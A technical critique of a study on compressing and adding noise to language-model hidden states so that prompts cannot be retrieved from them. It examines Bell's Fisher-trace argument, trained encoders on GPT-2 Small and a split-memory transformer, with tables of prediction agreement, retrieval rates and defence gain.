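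Finally, tr(F), which determines how much noise changes the output, does not always grow with the width d. Bell relies on this growth to argue that the full state cannot achieve the same balance. If the output depends only on h₁, adding a thousand entries that do not affect it leaves tr(F) unchanged. More generally, if the summary consists of r fixed perpendicular directions and the output depends on no others, tr(F) equals tr(F_q), so equally strong noise has the same effect on the output in both cases. The summary's advantage is then that it hides variation in the other directions.

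A rough calculation for the last layer also suggests that the trace need not grow with the width d. Each logit is a weighted sum of d normalised entries. If the terms in this sum are roughly independent, keeping the logits the same size when d doubles requires squared weights about half as large on average. The trace is a sum of d terms proportional to the squared weights, so it stays about the same if the typical size of the entries of h does not change.

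Bell's measurements do not establish growth with width either. In Mistral-7B, the trace falls from 59.9 at layer 4 to 1.6 at layer 31, although the width is 4,096 at both. Across models the trace varies by a factor of 60, but the models also differ in architecture, training and the scale of their hidden states. Scale alone matters because doubling every entry of the state and adjusting the later weights to compensate cuts the trace to a quarter without changing any prediction. A fair test would be to train the same architecture at several widths and measure the noise relative to how much the states vary between prompts.

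## What happened when such summaries were trained?

Bell trained small networks to compress the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. None of the 44 settings both preserved the model's most likely token for at least half the texts and limited a retrieval attack to finding at most half the prompts. Bell infers that the output depends on nearly all 768 dimensions, but the result could also be due to how the networks were designed and trained. He also trained the split-memory transformer, whose output depends mainly on a small part of each hidden state. The output's sensitivity did concentrate in that part, but the split-memory transformer predicted text much worse than an ordinary one after the same number of training steps.

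### Compressing the states of GPT-2 Small

Bell calls the first method predictive quotient release. An encoder turns the layer-6 state at each position into r numbers, and the operator adds Gaussian noise to them before releasing them. A decoder turns the noisy numbers back into a 768-entry vector, which the remaining layers of GPT-2 Small then process with their weights frozen.

The encoder normalises the state, multiplies it by a matrix to get 4r numbers, applies GELU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a mean and a variance for each of the r coordinates. At release, it outputs the means. The decoder also has one hidden layer of 4r units. For r = 64, the two networks together have about 445,000 parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 Small.

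The training loss has three terms. The first is the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and those it makes from the decoded states, over 16 tokens of continuation. The second, with weight β, penalises information in the summary. For a coordinate with mean μ and variance s², the penalty is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). This is zero for every state only if μ is always 0 and s is always 1, in which case the coordinate carries no information about the state. The third term, with weight γ, uses an adversarial network that learns to match noisy summaries to their prompts, while the encoder learns to make this matching harder.

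Bell tried r = 16, 32, 64 and 128, four values of β from 0.001 to 0.3, three of γ from 0 to 0.3, and noise with a standard deviation of 0 to 0.5. The 44 runs cover only part of the 192 possible combinations. Each run took 50,000 steps, with 128 excerpts of 64 tokens per step. He measured agreement as the share of 200 texts for which the most likely next token stayed the same, and tested retrieval with 2,000 summaries against 50,000 candidates. The table shows the results he reports in detail, all for r = 64.

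| β | γ | Noise | Agreement | Prompts retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 41.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 (three runs) | 3.5–5.5% | 26–34% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.0% | 2.2% |

Bell describes the three runs in the middle row as the closest to success, but the run with more noise did better on both measures. The difference in agreement may be due to chance, since 7.0% is 14 texts out of 200 and the other runs agreed on 7 to 11. Agreement this low might be no better than always predicting one common token, such as "the", a baseline he does not report.

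The first row differs from the others both in noise and in β, which differs by a factor of 100. Bell added noise only in runs with β of 0.01 or 0.1, so he never tested how much noise his best summary could tolerate.

The retrieval rates suggest that the larger β had already removed much of the summary's content. If all 64 coordinates varied independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the summaries of two random prompts would typically be about 11 apart. That is 57 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.2, so the attack would almost never fail. But it failed about 70% of the time, so most coordinates must have varied much less.

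The retrieval test may also understate the risk of the release. Bell measured agreement after replacing the states at every position, so an operator would have to release 64 summaries for a 64-token prompt. The attack compares only one summary with the candidates, so an attacker with all 64 would probably identify more prompts.

### Is the rank really close to 768?

Even without noise, encoding and decoding the states changed the most likely token for more than half the texts. Bell attributes this to a practical rank close to 768. The next table compares his noiseless results with an earlier measurement at the same layer that kept only the r directions the output is most sensitive to on average.

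| r | Hidden units (4r) | Agreement with trained summary | Agreement with top r directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20.5% | not reported |
| 32 | 128 | 29.0% | 4.1% |
| 64 | 256 | 41.5% | 10.6% |
| 128 | 512 | 38.5% | 19.6% |

A trained summary with 64 coordinates preserves the prediction more often than 256 fixed directions, which preserve it 31% of the time. The number of fixed directions needed is therefore a poor guide to how small a summary can be. Part of the advantage may arise because the decoder can restore the average state, while a projection sets part of it to zero. The comparison also used texts of different lengths.

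The drop from 83 of 200 texts at r = 64 to 77 at r = 128 is too small to interpret, because each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The increase from 41 texts at r = 16 to 83 at r = 64 is too large to be chance.

If agreement does level off at r = 64, that would count against Bell's explanation, because doubling the number of coordinates should help when the output depends on hundreds of further directions. An encoder with 128 coordinates can always match one with 64 by leaving half of its coordinates unused, which adds nothing to the penalty. A plateau well below 100% would therefore suggest a problem with the training or too strong a penalty.

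The encoder's hidden layer imposes another limit. Its first matrix reduces the normalised state to 4r numbers, so apart from the effect of normalisation, the encoder responds to only 4r fixed directions. For r = 64, even the 256 most sensitive directions hold only 74% of the gradient energy that Bell measured at this layer, so the encoder misses at least 26% however long it trains. The missing share is at least 44% for r = 32 and 59% for r = 16. Bell always changed the hidden layer's width together with r, but a wider hidden layer could avoid this loss without using more coordinates. The effect on agreement may be smaller than these shares suggest, because the decoder can partly infer the missing components if they correlate with the others across texts.

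Agreement is also a strict measure, because a small change in the probabilities can change the most likely token when two tokens are nearly tied. In Bell's noise experiments at this layer, agreement was 51% at a KL divergence of 0.47 nats and 34% at 1.08 nats. By that rough comparison, the best summary changed the predictions by somewhat less than one nat. Bell does not report that summary's divergence, which would have shown better how much of the output was preserved.

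Errors at earlier positions could also affect the prediction, because the later layers received reconstructed states there too, whereas the constant-rank theorem holds those states fixed. Four simple experiments could help to find the cause:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Expected result if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Too few coordinates | Raise r to 768 with a fixed, wide hidden layer | Agreement approaches 100% |
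| Networks too small | Widen or deepen them with r fixed at 64 | Agreement rises |
| Too little training | Train longer with r fixed at 64 | Agreement rises |
| Errors at earlier positions | Replace only the last state | Agreement rises |

Another useful test would be to apply the same encoder and training to the last layer of the split-memory transformer, where 128 numbers are known to determine the next-token logits exactly. If they failed there too, a high rank could not be the reason.

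### Training a summary to match the Jacobian

There is also a way to train an encoder without a decoder. *Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information* (2021) developed it for surrogate models, which are cheap approximations of functions that are expensive to compute. The method aligns the Jacobian of a summary g with the gradient of the target function u. At each input, it takes the gradient of u and removes whatever is a combination of the gradients of g's coordinates. The loss is the average squared length of the remainder:

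loss(g) = E |∇u − Π∇u|²,

where Π projects onto the span of the gradients of g's coordinates.

A loss of zero means that the summary passes the derivative test for sufficiency at almost every input.

In the three-variable example, let the target be s = h₁ + h₂², with gradient (1, 2h₂, 0). Suppose that h₂ is independent of the other entries and uniformly distributed between −½ and ½. The summary h₁ has gradient (1, 0, 0), leaving a remainder of 2h₂ and a loss of 1/3. The summary h₁ + h₂² has a loss of zero.

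To get from this loss to an error in the output, suppose we predict u by averaging it over all inputs with the same summary. The squared error is then the variance of u on each surface where g is constant. Along such a surface, the slope of u is exactly the remainder that the loss measures. The Poincaré inequality states that the variance of a function is at most a constant C times its average squared slope, so

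mean squared error ≤ C × loss(g).

For a uniform distribution on an interval of length 1, C is 1/π², or about 0.10. The bound for the summary h₁ is therefore 0.034, and the actual error, the variance of h₂², is 0.0056.

The constant C depends on how the inputs are distributed over the surfaces. Suppose s lies either between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, and the summary is s². This summary works locally, because the gradients of s and s² point along the same line everywhere, and the training loss is therefore zero. But it fails globally, because s² has the same value at s = 1.5 and s = −1.5. The surface where s² = 2.25 consists of two separate pieces, and a function can have zero slope along both pieces but take a different value on each, so no finite C exists.

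*Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information* says it is still hard to guarantee a finite C for practical nonlinear summaries. *Surrogate to Poincaré inequalities on manifolds for dimension reduction* (2025) says that minimising this bound may be far from optimal if C is large, but that the approach has performed well in practical examples.

In the 2021 experiments, the best number of coordinates depended on the amount of data. Two or three could work best with small samples, while keeping the full dimension could work best with large ones. If agreement in Bell's experiment does peak at r = 64, the peak could also depend on the training budget.

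The behaviour map has thousands of outputs rather than one. *Gradient-based collective and structured nonlinear dimension reduction with quadratic surrogates* (2026) considers a family of target functions that share a summary. It simplifies the loss by keeping, at each input, only the part of the gradients in an m-dimensional subspace, and proves that a summary that minimises the simplified loss nearly minimises the original.

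The proof uses a lower limit on the loss of any summary with m coordinates. For the behaviour map, one such limit is the energy of J outside its m strongest directions at each state, averaged over states. Computing it for m = 64 would test Bell's explanation directly. A high value would mean that no summary of 64 coordinates could capture most of the sensitivity, while a low value would mean that the local rank does not rule this out.

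For a language model, the gradient of the log-probability of a token sampled from the model's own predictions could replace ∇u. The same loss could also help diagnose the encoders that Bell has trained and released. If most of the gradient lay within the span of an encoder's gradients, the decoder would more likely be at fault. Otherwise, the encoder would be discarding directions that affect the model's predictions.

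### A transformer with a narrow output

Bell also tried to change the model instead of compressing its states. He first fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with four penalties meant to make prompts harder to distinguish in the directions that matter less to the output. None worked. One shrank all the distances between states by 17 to 19%, which does not help against an attacker who rescales them, and another nearly tripled the typical distance. But these runs were a poor test, because the fine-tuning itself had apparently damaged the model. Even when fine-tuned without a penalty, its loss was about 7.2 nats, which is worse than that of the split-memory transformer he trained from scratch.

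The split-memory transformer computes its logits only from the final trunk. Each layer updates the trunk u and the memory v as follows:

u → u + Bᵤ(LN(u + γWv))
v → v + Bᵥ(LN(v + W′u))

Bᵤ and Bᵥ are separate transformer blocks, LN is layer normalisation, and W and W′ are learned matrices. The trunk affects the memory freely, but the memory affects the trunk only through a connection whose strength γ starts at 0.01 and changes during training. (This γ is unrelated to the weight of the adversary.)

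To judge such models, Bell uses a predicted defence gain, G. It compares equal noise in every direction with noise arranged to hide the differences between prompts as well as possible, at the same predicted cost in KL divergence. G is the attacker's average signal with equal noise divided by the signal with the best noise. If direction i holds a share fᵢ of the output's sensitivity and a share sᵢ of the squared differences between prompts, and the two matrices have the same axes, then

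G = 1/(Σ √(fᵢsᵢ))².

If one direction holds 90% of the sensitivity and 10% of the differences between prompts, and a second holds the other 10% and 90%, G is 1/(0.3 + 0.3)², or about 2.8. If each direction's share of the sensitivity equals its share of the differences, G is 1. The gain is large when prompts differ mainly in directions that hardly affect the output, because the operator can add a lot of noise there.

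Attacks can succeed even when G is high. In Qwen3-14B, G was 8.3, but the best attack identified every prompt under either kind of noise. Dividing the signal by 8.3 divides the distance between two states by only 2.9, so states that were 50 standard deviations apart would still be 17 apart.

Bell trained three split-memory transformers and an ordinary GPT, each with 12 layers and a width of 768, for 20,000 steps on Wikipedia text. Two of the split-memory models were trained with an added penalty on how sensitive the logits were to the memory. The ranges cover layers 4, 6 and 8.

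| Model | Gradient energy in top 128 directions | Predicted gain G | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT | 21–24% | 1.1–1.3 | 4.23 |
| Trunk of 128, with penalty | 99.2–99.9% | 7.3–11.7 | 5.80 |
| Trunk of 128, no penalty | 99.5–99.7% | 8.3–11.9 | 5.82 |
| Trunk of 64, with penalty | 99.8% | 20.7–32.7 | 6.08 |

The figure for the ordinary GPT is surprisingly low, since the top 128 directions hold 56% of the energy in the pretrained GPT-2 Small, which has the same width. This may be because Bell computed these figures from the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, as his appendix suggests. The diagonal gives the energy in individual entries of the state, not in the strongest directions. If an output equals h₁ + h₂, for example, each entry holds half the energy, but the direction (1, 1) holds all of it. Using the diagonal can only make the figures too low, so the split models' sensitivity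 is certainly concentrated, but the contrast with the ordinary model may be smaller than it looks.

The architecture guarantees this concentration only at the last layer. At earlier layers, every path from the memory to the next-token logits passes through the connection with strength γ. The energy in the memory directions therefore scales with γ², and at γ = 0.01 it is about a ten-thousandth of its value at γ = 1, other things being equal. Training could have undone this by increasing γ or W, but it evidently did not in these runs, since the model without the penalty was just as concentrated. The concentration thus comes mostly from the design and the small initial γ, and does not indicate that ordinary models need only 128 directions.

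The architecture accounts for only part of the gain. If the sensitivity were spread evenly over a trunk of 128 dimensions and the differences between prompts evenly over all 768, G would be 768/128, or 6. A higher gain requires prompts to differ less in the sensitive directions than an even spread would imply, and this depends on the random initial weights:

| Run | Share of prompt differences in the 128 most sensitive directions | G |
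|---|---|---|
| Even spread, for comparison | 16.7% | 6 |
| Seed 0 | 8.2% | 9.9 |
| Seed 1 | 5.2% | 16.5 |
| Seed 2 | 2.5% | 32.4 |

The ordinary GPT had a gain of 1.27 or 1.28 with each of the three seeds. A figure in Bell's preprint places three layers of a split-memory transformer inside the region of moderate usefulness and privacy that none of the noise settings reached. But his tables for this model don't include agreement or attack success, the measures that define the region.

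The higher loss is the main drawback. The ordinary GPT's loss of 4.23 nats corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 1.5% for the correct token, and a loss of 5.80 nats corresponds to 0.3%. One appendix gives the ordinary model's loss as about 5.6 nats, which would reduce the gap to 0.2 nats, and doesn't explain the difference from the main table. Another appendix repeats the gap of 1.57 nats, so 4.23 is more likely to be correct. Bell has released the training logs, which should show which figure is right.

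Size explains some of the gap. Bell says each model has about 90 million parameters, but elsewhere he lists 89 million for the split model and 124 million for the ordinary one. Most of the split model's parameters are in the embeddings and the memory. The dimensions he gives imply that the trunk's 12 blocks have about 2.4 million parameters, compared with 85 million in the ordinary model's blocks. If the memory hardly affects the trunk, the predictions come from little more than a transformer of width 128. Training such a transformer on its own would show whether the memory improves the predictions. If it does not, an operator could leave it out.

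After 80,000 training steps, one split-memory transformer reached a loss of 4.20 nats and a gain of 31. It took four times as many steps as the ordinary model to reach that loss. Bell gives no loss for an ordinary model trained for 80,000 steps, so the gap between the two models at that length is unknown. The highest gain in the same series was 46.5, after 5,000 steps, when the loss was 6.86 nats.

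In larger models trained on the same amount of text, the gap grew from 1.18 nats at about 30 million parameters to 2.15 nats at about 1 billion, while the split models' gain stayed between 9.8 and 28.8. Bell notes that a billion-parameter model would need about 20 billion tokens, far more than the 164 million used, so the trend may not hold with adequate training. At about 1 billion parameters, the top 128 directions held only 36% of the gradient energy. This does not mean that the output had come to depend on the memory, because the trunk had grown to 512 dimensions, and an even spread over it would put just 25% of the energy in 128 directions. Bell would have to measure the share of the energy in the whole trunk to find out.
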